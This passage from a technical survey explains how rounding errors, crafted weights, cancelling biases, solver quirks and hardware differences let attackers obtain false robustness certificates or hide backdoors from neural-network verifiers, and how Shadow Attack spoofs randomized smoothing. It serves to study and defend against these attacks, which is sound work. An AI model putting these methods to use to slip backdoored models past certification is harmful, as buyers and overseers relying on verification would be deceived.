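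Smaller steps would not be enough, because the gradient describes how the scores would change in exact arithmetic and is practically the same at x + δ as at all of its neighbours. The rounding errors that distinguish those neighbours do not follow the gradient. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* by changing a single pixel by at most a millionth. No hidden unit switched on or off, so the scores should have changed linearly, but they changed irregularly.

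The gradient can therefore bring the attacker to the boundary, but the rest of the search is trial and error. Testing every possible value is infeasible, because even one coordinate has about 131,000 possible 64-bit floating-point values between 10 and 10.00000000023.

### Two ways to measure a perturbation

The length of a perturbation is also computed, and rounding can make the result too small. Jin and colleagues therefore count successes under two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the length computed by ordinary numerical software is at most R̃. In the strong model, the true length must be at most R̃, which they check by computing an upper bound on the length, rounding up at every step.

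On the three-digit computer, the perturbation (−2.01, −2.01) has a true length of 2.8426, just outside the certified radius of 2.84, but a program that rounds after every operation computes its length as 2.84. The perturbation therefore succeeds in the weak model but fails in the strong one. The neighbouring perturbation (−2.00, −2.01) succeeds in both.

Only a strong success proves that a certificate is false, because the altered input in a weak success may lie slightly outside the certified radius. A weak success can still cause trouble in a system that measures distances with ordinary software, because the system would treat the input as covered by the guarantee.

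### Results on linear classifiers

The radius of a linear classifier can be computed exactly, which leaves no margin to absorb rounding errors. Jin and colleagues first attacked random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, testing 10,000 of each size. As the number of inputs grew, the success rate rose and then levelled off at about 50% under the weak threat model and 5% under the strong one. They attribute the 50% to the direction of rounding, since the attack can work only if the program overestimates the radius, which happened about half the time.

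The overestimates in these tests were around 10⁻¹⁵ in the 64-bit format. No single constant could be subtracted from every certified radius to make it safe for all models and inputs. Jin and colleagues constructed a case with an enormous bias and inputs and tiny weights, in which the error reached about 1,000. Subtracting 0.1 would not correct that error, even though it is a tiny fraction of the radius, which is above 10¹⁶.

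They then used real images to train 45 linear support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Each classifier distinguished two MNIST digits, with an accuracy between 91% and 99%. For each test image, the attack sampled 5,000 neighbours. In the weak model, it succeeded against 44 of the 45 classifiers, and its highest success rate was 23.24%, on the classifier for 1 and 5. In the strong model, it succeeded against 11, with a highest rate of 0.16%.

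Each classifier had about 2,000 test images, so the strong successes were one to three images per affected classifier, or about 15 of roughly 90,000 attempts. Most of the weak successes therefore no longer counted as successes when distance was measured strictly, at least with this number of samples.

### Results on neural-network verifiers

Verifiers only check a radius that the user supplies, so Jin and colleagues reversed the order of the attack. They moved each test image in small steps until its predicted class changed, measured how far it had moved, and ran the verifier with exactly that distance as the radius. The verifier should report that the model is not robust, because the attack has already found a counterexample. They measured all these distances under the weak model.

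The tests covered Beta-CROWN and a mixed-integer solver, which represents each undecided ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches through the combinations. All the networks classified MNIST digits.

| Verifier | Network | Images with a counterexample | Images wrongly verified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 1 hidden unit, constrained weights, digits 0 and 1 only | 2,078 | 53 | 2.6% |
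| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden units, constrained weights | 8,406 | 5,108 | 60.8% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden units, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 | 15.8% |

The Beta-CROWN result comes from a network with a single hidden unit, so it is weak evidence about the much larger networks that people verify with this tool. In the two constrained networks, training kept the hidden layer's weights and biases nonnegative. Every hidden unit then stays active on ordinary images, so the network behaves like a linear classifier and the attacker has an exact direction to search in. The constraint also reduced the larger network's accuracy to 84.14%. The result from the ordinarily trained network, which had an accuracy of 96.73%, is the most relevant of the three, although that network is also small.

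The attacker also chose the radius. The test images were unaltered, but the verifier was run on each one at a radius where the correct answer had only just changed from robust to not robust. The counterexample lay at most one step of 0.00001 beyond the boundary. Someone who verifies every image at a fixed radius of 0.3 would see this error only on images whose distance to the boundary is almost exactly 0.3. The solver therefore failed on 15.8% of images at radii chosen to make it fail, and the share of false certificates in ordinary use would be far lower.

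### Results on randomized smoothing

Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, with the failure probability α set to 0.1%. The base classifier had 100 hidden units and distinguished the digits 0 and 1. They searched for a perturbation that fooled this base classifier, generated 1,000 neighbours of that perturbation and submitted them to the smoothed classifier.

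The highest rate comes from their most extreme setting, which added noise of standard deviation σ = 7 to pixels between 0 and 1 and used only 100 noisy copies of each image. With 10,000 copies, the rate at σ = 7 fell to 4.79%. At σ = 1, it was 0.05%, or one image out of 2,115. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to compute each certificate.

Sampling error could explain much of the 21.11%. Suppose the correct class would get 55% of the votes near the edge of the certified radius with infinitely many samples. The certificate would then be true there, but a vote among 100 noisy copies would still give the wrong result about 13% of the time. An attacker who repeats the vote for 1,000 neighbouring inputs would almost certainly see at least one wrong result, even in exact arithmetic. With 10,000 copies per vote, this would practically never happen.

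Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability of smoothing. Their results show that the predictions of a poorly sampled smoothed classifier are unstable near the certified radius, but not that rounding is the cause.

### Changing the image instead of the radius

Jia and Rinard had earlier attacked a complete verifier, MIPVerify, at the commonly used ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and PGD training had made them fairly robust. Most test images are either clearly robust or clearly not robust at a fixed radius, so rounding would not affect the verifier's answer for them. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until the answer was about to change.

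They began with a test image that MIPVerify had certified and multiplied all its pixels by a factor between 0 and 1. They used binary search to look for two factors less than 10⁻⁷ apart such that MIPVerify certified the brighter image and rejected the darker one. The margin then had to be almost zero somewhere within the certified radius of the brighter image. They used MIPVerify to find an input with nearly the smallest margin.

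The attack then added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input and kept each change that lowered the margin computed by the running network. It repeated this up to 1,000 times across the whole image. This last stage used no gradients because the scores fluctuate randomly at this scale.

Jia and Rinard tried this in 320 cases, using 32 images from each dataset and five programs for computing the convolutional layers. They found false certificates in 82 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. In 18 cases they needed no random changes, because the running network already misclassified the input that the verifier had returned. Many attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time before locating the critical point precisely.

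The attack succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images when the program running the network used the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors. It succeeded on only 6 when another program ran the same weights on the same graphics card. A certificate that is false for one program may therefore be true for another.

Jin and colleagues consider their attack stronger than Jia and Rinard's because it starts from unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard's counterexamples lie within the certified radius of the darkened image but outside that of the original. However, Jin and colleagues chose the radius to suit each image when they attacked verifiers, which Jia and Rinard did not do. Both attacks needed to adjust either the image or the radius to reach a case in which the verifier had almost no room for error.

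### When the checking program decides

If rounding determines the class, whether a counterexample is valid can depend on the computer that checks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, one with counterexamples checked exactly and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The competition's organisers allowed the tolerance because the same counterexample sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware.

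A tolerance can also make two contradictory answers correct. One verifier may prove that no counterexample exists within the stated limits, while another finds one just outside them that the tolerance allows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The input must now meet the original limits exactly, and a fixed version of one program computes the output. If the output fails the exact check but passes with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the submitting tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that gave the opposite answer. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes decisions reproducible, but another program might still classify a borderline input differently.

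### Whether slack in the certifier absorbs rounding

Incomplete certifiers might avoid the problem because their bounds leave some slack. Jia and Rinard found some support for this with CROWN, which certified 29 of their 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to the limit.

Lipschitz certifiers are also conservative, and Murray tested whether this protects the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray attacked the same three image classifiers as in the previous section, with their original weights.

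The first search could use any input that the floating-point format can represent. It started from a test image and used DeepFool, a gradient-based attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps towards the nearest boundary until the class changes. It then repeatedly halved the line between the original and altered images, which produced two inputs so close together that the certifier accepted the first at a radius equal to the distance between them, although the network gave the second a different class. Finally, it moved the first input away from the boundary to make the false certificate's radius as large as possible.

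Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each model and confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic. In the models' usual 32-bit format, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The certified inputs were still recognisable images, but the search had moved them almost onto the boundary. When Murray ran the same models in other formats, the radii changed roughly in line with the rounding errors.

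| Format | Largest relative error of one normal operation | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second search was closer to normal use. It started from unaltered test images and used the models' standard radii, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Both images in a counterexample had to have 8-bit pixel values, as ordinary image files do. Murray ran PGD around every certified test image, about 22,500 in total, rounded each point it reached to 8-bit values and checked how the 32-bit network classified it. The search found no counterexample.

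This does not prove that all the certificates are true, but a separate test on CIFAR-10 makes the result more convincing. Gradient attacks that were not restricted to 8-bit values showed that 3,342 of the 10,000 test images were not robust at the standard radius. Murray's count of the remaining images implies that the certifier had certified none of these 3,342.

### Why both results hold

The Lipschitz test certifies x if its computed margin is above L · ε. For rounding to make the certificate false, the errors in the computed margins at x and at the counterexample x′ must together make up for both the amount by which x passed the test and the difference between L · ε and the true drop in margin from x to x′.

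The small network from the first section shows how much the effect of rounding depends on the radius. Its constant for the margin between A and B is 2.5, but that margin never changes at a rate above about 1.80, so the test overestimates the fall in the margin by at least 0.70 · ε. Suppose the rounding errors add up to at most 10⁻⁶. At ε = 0.3, the overestimate is at least 0.21, about 200,000 times as large as the errors, so rounding cannot turn a certified A into a B. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the overestimate may be only 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller than the largest possible error, so an input that barely passes the test can have a false certificate.

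The rounding errors depend on the size of the numbers inside the network, not on the distance between the two inputs, so they do not shrink along with ε. A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because its product with a small enough ε would still be less than the errors.

Restricting inputs to 8-bit images gives further protection at tiny radii. If pixels range from 0 to 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.0039 apart, so no two different images can be within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each other. A pair of ordinary image files therefore cannot refute the false certificates from the first search when the network runs in the 32-bit format. In the 16-bit format, the radii reach 0.009, more than two steps in pixel value.

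### Consequences for users

These results suggest that rounding is a small risk when a conservative certifier is used on normally trained 32-bit models at standard radii. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't check how large the network's rounding errors are, so it would issue the same certificates if they were large. Murray shows that an attacker who can alter the weights can make these errors large enough to matter.

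The risk is higher with exact formulas and complete verifiers, which leave little or no slack. It also rises if a user asks for the largest radius the certifier will accept for each input, because this removes most of the slack that a fixed radius would leave. Low-precision networks have larger errors, and sensor readings or tabular data may lack the fixed spacing of 8-bit images.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a model at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the error in the verified radius can be much larger than that margin for some networks. A certifier needs a proven bound on the rounding errors, for example from interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every computed number. Such a bound applies only to certain ways of running the network, so Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

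## Attackers who also choose the weights or the execution environment

Rounding errors are usually too small to matter in normally trained networks at standard radii. But an attacker who sets the weights can make these errors large, and can exploit flaws in a certifier that ordinary weights would never trigger. A buyer who runs a trusted certifier on a published model may then get excellent results only because the seller built the weights to produce them.

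In the attacks described so far, the attacker used gradient descent to find an input that the certifier gets wrong. An attacker who sets the weights can often get false certificates by simple arithmetic instead. Researchers then use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the inputs that refute those certificates, and a suspicious buyer can run the same search.

### Making the Lipschitz constants too small

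The certifier that Leino's group released estimates the operator norm of each hidden layer by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the ratio ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖ then approximates the norm. After each multiplication, the program rescales v to a length of 1 so that the numbers do not grow too large. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant to the length:

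v ← MᵀMv / ( ‖MᵀMv‖ + 10⁻⁹ ).

Tobler and colleagues found that this constant causes errors when the weights are small. If ‖MᵀMv‖ is near 1, adding 10⁻⁹ makes no practical difference. If the norm is much less than 10⁻⁹, the new vector's length is far below 1, and each repetition shortens the vector further.

They give the example of a network with one hidden unit of weight 10⁻⁵ and two output weights, 1 and −1. The hidden layer's true constant is 10⁻⁵, so multiplying v by MᵀM scales its length by 10⁻¹⁰. If v starts with length 1, its length after the first round is 10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹), or 1/11. After three more rounds it is 1/11,111.

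A shorter v would not change the ratio ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖ by itself, because Mv shrinks in proportion. Tobler and colleagues don't explain the last step, but their result fits a program that also adds 10⁻⁹ to the squared length of v in the final division. After four rounds, the squared length is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, which gives

10⁻⁵ · √(8.1 / 9.1) ≈ 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

This matches the reported estimate. If the explanation is right, a fifth round would lower the estimate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, although extra rounds are supposed to make it more accurate.

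The constant for the margin between the two classes should be 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the program computes 1.89 × 10⁻⁵. If the hidden unit is linear, the input x = 1 has a margin of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and is exactly 1 away from the boundary at x = 0. The program would certify it at any radius below 1.06.

An attacker can make this 6% error as large as they like by repeatedly halving every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubling every weight in the last. The scores stay the same, because a ReLU turns half the input into half the output and the doubled weights make up the difference. The true Lipschitz constants also stay the same, because one factor halves while the other doubles. But the estimate for the halved layer becomes less accurate with each repetition. After 20 repetitions, a layer that had a norm of 1 has a norm of about 10⁻⁶, and the square of that, 10⁻¹², is a thousand times smaller than the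 constant that the program adds.

Tobler and colleagues did this to an MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, which they had trained without protection against adversarial examples. At a radius of 1.58, about five times the usual one, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%. It had certified all but about three of the images the model classified correctly.

They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. They do not name the attack, but they used PGD and two related gradient methods elsewhere in the study. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can be robust, so true robust accuracy is no higher than 13.18%. A buyer who ran a gradient attack as well as the certifier would easily have noticed the contradiction.

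Tobler and colleagues add that an attacker who chooses only the initial weights can cause the same error, even if the victim then trains the model with Leino's robust method. Their detailed examples are tiny networks with training data chosen to leave the weights unchanged, so it is unclear how often the flaw would survive normal training.

A related flaw affects networks with extremely small weights. For a network with two weights of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal numbers in the 32-bit format, the program computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0, probably because the square of such a weight is too small for the format to hold. The program then certifies every output at every radius.

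### Power iteration without the programming error

Power iteration would still be unsafe without the added constant. No vector is stretched by more than the operator norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too low for a certifier, which needs an upper bound.

*How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025), a blog post from research at ISTA in Austria, shows how to build matrices for which the estimate improves very slowly. Such a matrix scales one direction by 1 and all the others by slightly less than 1. A random starting vector lies mostly in the other directions, and each step only slightly increases the share that lies in the direction scaled by 1. In a network with 27 such layers and about 65,000 inputs per layer, the program needs at least 1,000 steps per layer to reduce the total error to 10%, and at least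 10,000 to reduce it to 1%.

An attacker could use these matrices deliberately, but the post suggests that training might also produce similar ones, because it favors weights that give a low estimate. The post also proves an upper limit on the number of steps needed, which depends on how closely the starting vector points in the right direction. A program that starts from a random vector and runs long enough can therefore bound its error with high probability. Tobler and colleagues instead use a method that approaches the norm from above, so stopping early can only make their certifier more cautious.

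### Adding biases that cancel

A certifier with correct Lipschitz constants can still issue false certificates if rounding changes the model's scores. Murray showed this on Tobler's formally verified certifier by adding large biases to the three image classifiers from the previous sections.

In the MNIST model, Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and set the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel. But the 32-bit format can store numbers near 1,000,000 only in steps of 0.0625. A hidden unit's value of 0.40 becomes 1,000,000.40, which is stored as 1,000,000.375. Subtracting the million leaves 0.375, an error of 0.025. Without the added bias, the error in storing 0.40 would have been about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The output layer adds many such terms, and its own additions cause further errors in proportion to the inflated values.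 Murray found that the biases magnified the difference between the exact and computed scores about a million times.

Even in exact arithmetic, the altered model computes a slightly different function from the original. The added bias keeps every unit in the last hidden layer positive, so the ReLUs there no longer set any values to zero. This lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The other two models each lost less than two percentage points. The Lipschitz constants did not change, because they depend only on each layer's weights, not its biases.

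The results at the standard radii were as follows.

| Model | Added bias | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The certifier had accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The same search had found no counterexamples on the original models. Both images in every counterexample again had 8-bit pixel values, so limiting the certifier to such images would not have prevented the failures.

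Murray ran PGD on a 64-bit copy of each model, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller. The gradient led the search to images with a small margin, and the rounding errors in the 32-bit model were sometimes large enough to change their class. This search can miss images with a larger margin where the rounding error is unusually large, so the counts in the table are lower bounds.

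The biases refuted a much smaller share of certificates than the halving attack did, but they work against a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof. That proof applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, for which the certificates are true. However, a bias of a million is easy to spot in a list of weights, and Murray did not try to hide it.

### Exploiting the solver inside a complete verifier

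In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used numbers large enough to make a verifier's calculation fail. Their main target was MIPVerify, which Jia and Rinard had also attacked. MIPVerify turns a robustness question into a set of equations and inequalities and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The solver calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and may add numbers in a different order than the network does.

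The attack relies on a unit that computes

C = ReLU( ω · B − ω + 1 ),

where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Earlier units make B equal to 1 when x is at most 0.5 and less than 1 when x is larger. In exact arithmetic, C is therefore 1 for the lower half of the inputs, and it is 0 for practically all of the upper half, because subtracting ω leaves a large negative number. The network assigns the first class when C is 1 and the second when C is 0.

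The 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, so ω + 1 rounds to ω. When x is at most 0.5, the running network computes ω − ω and then adds 1, which correctly gives 1. A solver that adds the 1 to ω before subtracting gets 0. It then computes C as 0 for every input and assigns the whole range to the second class.

Zombori and colleagues tested 500 versions of the earlier units with 17 values of ω each. They used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a different class from x = 0.75. Every input below 0.5 does, but MIPVerify reported in every case that no such input exists. This happened with each of three solvers, two of them commercial.

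A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers whose weights have the same product. With 50 layers, the average weight is only about 2. For every ω above 2⁵⁴, MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer every time. At 2⁵⁴ itself, between 92% and 99% of the networks misled it with all three solvers.

#### A backdoor that verification misses

The unit can act as a hidden switch in a useful classifier. Zombori and colleagues built it into an MNIST network that other researchers had trained to be robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. If the top left pixel is above 0.05, the altered network adds one to its answer, so it labels a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the network performs normally on the test set.

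An attacker can trigger the switch from any test image with a change well within the radius of 0.1, so the true share of images that are misclassified or not robust is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues also tried their networks on four other verifiers, without tuning the settings.

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with the backdoor |
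|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct answer | Not tested |
| Neurify | Wrong answer at large radii | Wrongly verified all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Wrong answer after a small change to the network | Wrongly verified 180 of 980 images |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | Wrongly verified 33 of 980 images |

They describe these results as preliminary. Neurify produced infinite and undefined values during the calculation, so its failures may be due to programming errors. RefinePoly combines a bound-propagation method, DeepPoly, with a solver like MIPVerify's. It is unclear from the 33 wrong answers which of the two parts failed. On the other 947 images, RefinePoly could not reach a decision, which is a safe response.

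Sound bound propagation avoids the errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited in MIPVerify's solver. But Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can also design an architecture and weights that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

#### Whether PGD finds the backdoor

An attack that simply runs the network can find adversarial examples that the verifier misses. PGD with 40 steps found them for more than 30% of the images. The switch gives PGD no useful gradient, but the original classifier's gradient happened to increase the top left pixel on many images, which triggered the switch. An attack that starts from random images succeeded on more than 90%, because a random image usually has a bright enough pixel in that corner.

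Zombori and colleagues then changed the trigger to a pattern of nine pixels, about half of which must be above 0.05 and the rest below. Both attacks now succeeded on less than 3% of images, the same as on the network without a backdoor. A random image rarely contains the full pattern, and there is no reason to expect the classifier's gradient to lead to it. A buyer who runs both MIPVerify and PGD could therefore get two reassuring results for a network that has an adversarial example near every image.

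#### Changing the weights slightly before verification

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect test accuracy, but it stops the two large terms inside the switch from cancelling. When ω is 2⁵⁴, they typically differ by millions, so the added 1 no longer decides the result.

If the difference is negative, the switch stays off permanently and the backdoor no longer works. If it is positive, the switch still works, but rounding no longer hides it from the verifier. The two outcomes are about equally likely. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the danger for 98.3% of test images. The buyer can repeat the test with new random changes, or deploy the altered network instead of the original.

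The same approach, with larger changes, might expose Murray's models. A change of one part in 100,000 would move each bias of a million by up to 10, so the output layer would no longer cancel the biases. Accuracy would probably collapse, alerting the buyer. Murray does not report such a test. Random changes would not help against the halving attack, because slightly different small weights are still small enough to mislead the program.

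### Theoretical soundness and practical soundness

Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity instead exploited cases where the verifier is right about the network in real numbers but the deployed program behaves differently. They call such a verifier theoretically but not practically sound, because its bounds contain every output in exact arithmetic but miss some that the deployed program can produce.

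The order of addition alone can cause this. Suppose a unit adds 1,000, −1,000 and 1 on the three-digit computer from the previous section. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, the result is 1. If it adds 1,000 and 1 first, the sum of 1,001 rounds to 1,000, and the final result is 0.

Precision has a similar effect. The 32-bit floating-point format cannot store 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0. In the 64-bit format it gets 1.

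Interval arithmetic does not automatically cover these differences. It rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after each operation, so the interval is certain to contain the exact result. On the three-digit computer, a verifier that adds 1,000 and −1,000 first gets an interval from 0 to 0, and adding 1 gives an interval from 1 to 1. This interval contains the exact sum, but a deployed program that uses the other order returns 0, which is outside it. If the verifier had used that order too, its final interval would have been from 0 to 10, which contains both results.

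Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants can be sound in theory but unsound in practice. They also built networks in which the order or precision of the arithmetic triggers a backdoor. A unit like the one above can be 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on the attacker's chosen machine, and the rest of the network can use this value to switch to harmful behaviour. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these attacks.

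The attacker designs the switch directly, without a gradient search, and the input does not have to contain a trigger. If the buyer runs PGD on a machine where the switch is off, the network behaves well there and PGD cannot find the backdoor. The buyer would have to run PGD in the environment where the model will be used.

A verifier cannot realistically check every possible order. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and one layer may contain thousands of longer sums. A general error bound covers all the orders at once but is much wider. For the three numbers above, the standard bound allows an error of about 20, so the verifier could only place the result between roughly −19 and 21. It would not certify the malicious network, but such wide bounds can also make it reject harmless ones. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to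 achieve than theoretical soundness.

### How realistic these attackers are

The attacker who publishes a model needs the least access. People routinely download models trained by strangers, and a seller has a motive to exaggerate a model's robustness. Zombori and colleagues point out that regulators may one day require certification before a system can be sold, which would give developers a reason to mislead the certifier. The halving attack takes a few lines of code, but it depends on an error in one program, and the buyer can detect the attack by running PGD or computing the norms with another method.

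Hidden backdoors require more skill, and they are useful only if the attacker can later send the trigger to the deployed model. Zombori and colleagues' attack also requires the running network to add the numbers inside the switch in the right order. They argue that the network's creator may control that order too, because a verifier normally receives the network's structure and weights but not the order of its sums.

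Someone with full control of the machine that runs the model could simply replace the model after certification. The attacks by Szász and colleagues are therefore more worrying when the attacker only knows which hardware or software the buyer will use. The model then passes certification, stays unaltered and misbehaves only after deployment.

Ordinary graphics cards differ enough to make this plausible. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same short matrix calculation on two Nvidia cards. The exact answer was 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because they grouped the additions differently.

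They used such differences to make image classifiers give a chosen image one label on one card and a different label on another. No gradient describes how rounding differs between the cards, so they worked in two stages. They first used gradient descent on the weights to make the two highest scores for the chosen image nearly equal. They then generated 256 versions of the model by reordering its sums or flipping five bits in its weights, and looked for one on which the cards disagreed. They repeated both stages up to six times.

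The attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of cards that computed different results. It failed only for one of the three models on one pair of cards, because both cards gave identical outputs for that model. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The success rate was lower when the attack targeted several images at once, but it stayed above 50% for up to four images.

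Möller and colleagues did not test their backdoors against a certifier. The backdoors would probably fail, because the chosen image ends up almost exactly on the decision boundary, and a sound certifier would not certify it at any useful radius. To get a false certificate at a standard radius, an attacker needs a network in which a tiny rounding difference changes the scores greatly, as in the switches that Szász and colleagues built. Nobody has yet reported such a network among the models people use.

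## Spoofing experiments: true certificates attached to wrong labels

Spoofing attacks don't violate the certifier's soundness. The attacker moves an image further than the certified radius and deep into a wrong class, where the certifier correctly reports that no small change would alter the label. The attacker needs only white-box access and a large change that people fail to notice, not a programming error, a rounding error or control over the weights.

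Soundness sets a minimum size for that change. Suppose a certifier gives the original image x a radius of R₁ and the altered image x′ a radius of R₂, and the two have different labels. The regions that the certificates cover cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels at once. Therefore

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R₁ + R₂.

In the small network from the first section, the Lipschitz test gives the input (1.4, 2.4) the label B with a radius of 0.12, and the input (2, 2) the label A with a radius of 0.4. The attacker who moved the first input to the second covered a distance of 0.72, more than the required 0.52, which is the sum of the two radii.

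Such attacks are practical because an image can move a large Euclidean distance without looking much different to people. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a common test for smoothing, and a typical input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. Brightening every pixel by 5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 is hard to notice, but it moves the image a distance of about 7.6 when pixel values are rescaled to range from 0 to 1. Even at a radius of 3, less than half that distance, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for only 12% of ImageNet images.

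### The objective of Shadow Attack

Ghiasi and colleagues built their spoofing method, Shadow Attack, around changes of this kind. PGD limits the length of the perturbation δ. Shadow Attack drops that limit and adds penalties for changes that people would notice. For a chosen wrong label t, it searches for the δ that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ).

The surrogate loss L falls as the certificate for t gets stronger, and the weights λ set the importance of each penalty:

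- C, the colour penalty, averages the size of the change in each of the red, green and blue channels and adds up the squares of the three averages. It discourages large overall shifts.
- TV, the smoothness penalty, is based on total variation, which measures how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels.
- D, the channel penalty, grows when the three channels change by different amounts. Keeping it low makes pixels lighter or darker without altering their hue.

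Suppose δ brightens every value by 0.02. The smoothness and channel penalties are zero, and the colour penalty is only 3 × 0.02² = 0.0012. A checkerboard that alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 has the same length and colour penalty, but its neighbouring pixels differ by 0.04 everywhere, so the smoothness penalty is large. The penalties therefore steer the search towards soft shadows and highlights rather than the fine noise that PGD typically produces.

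Ghiasi and colleagues tested one version of the attack that changes each channel separately and another that applies the same grey pattern to all three, which makes D zero. They ran the search for every wrong label and kept the best result. On ImageNet that would have taken too long, so they tried only ten labels.

### Averaging the loss over noisy copies

Against randomized smoothing, the attacker wants as many noisy copies as possible to get the wrong label, because the radius depends on that share. The vote count has no useful gradient, so Ghiasi and colleagues replaced it with the cross-entropy loss, averaged over n noisy copies:

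L(x + δ, t) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pₜ(x + δ + ηᵢ).

Here ηᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and pₜ is the probability the base classifier gives t. A copy contributes 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the copies where the wrong label still has a low probability influence the search most. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the label changes. At that point the base classifier still gives the noisy copies different labels, so the certifier returns a tiny radius or abstains.

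The main experiments used 400 noisy copies and 300 gradient steps, but ten steps were enough in a smaller test on CIFAR-10. The three-channel version found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and the grey version for 98.5% of them. The table gives the mean certified radii, with standard deviations in brackets.

| σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, spoofed | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, spoofed |
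|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | not reported | not reported |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) |
| 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) |
| 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed radii were larger on average than the natural ones across noise levels. On ImageNet, they were larger only at σ = 0.25, by just 0.01, and were almost 40% smaller at the two higher noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues nevertheless write that the spoofed radii were larger on average across their models and noise levels. The attack tried only ten wrong labels, which may explain part of the shortfall on ImageNet, since the easiest label to spoof was usually not among them.

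They also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples made for the smoothed model. At σ = 0.5, this training raised the mean radius of natural images from 0.47 to 0.60 but left the mean spoofed radius at 0.65.

### Using the verifier's own training loss

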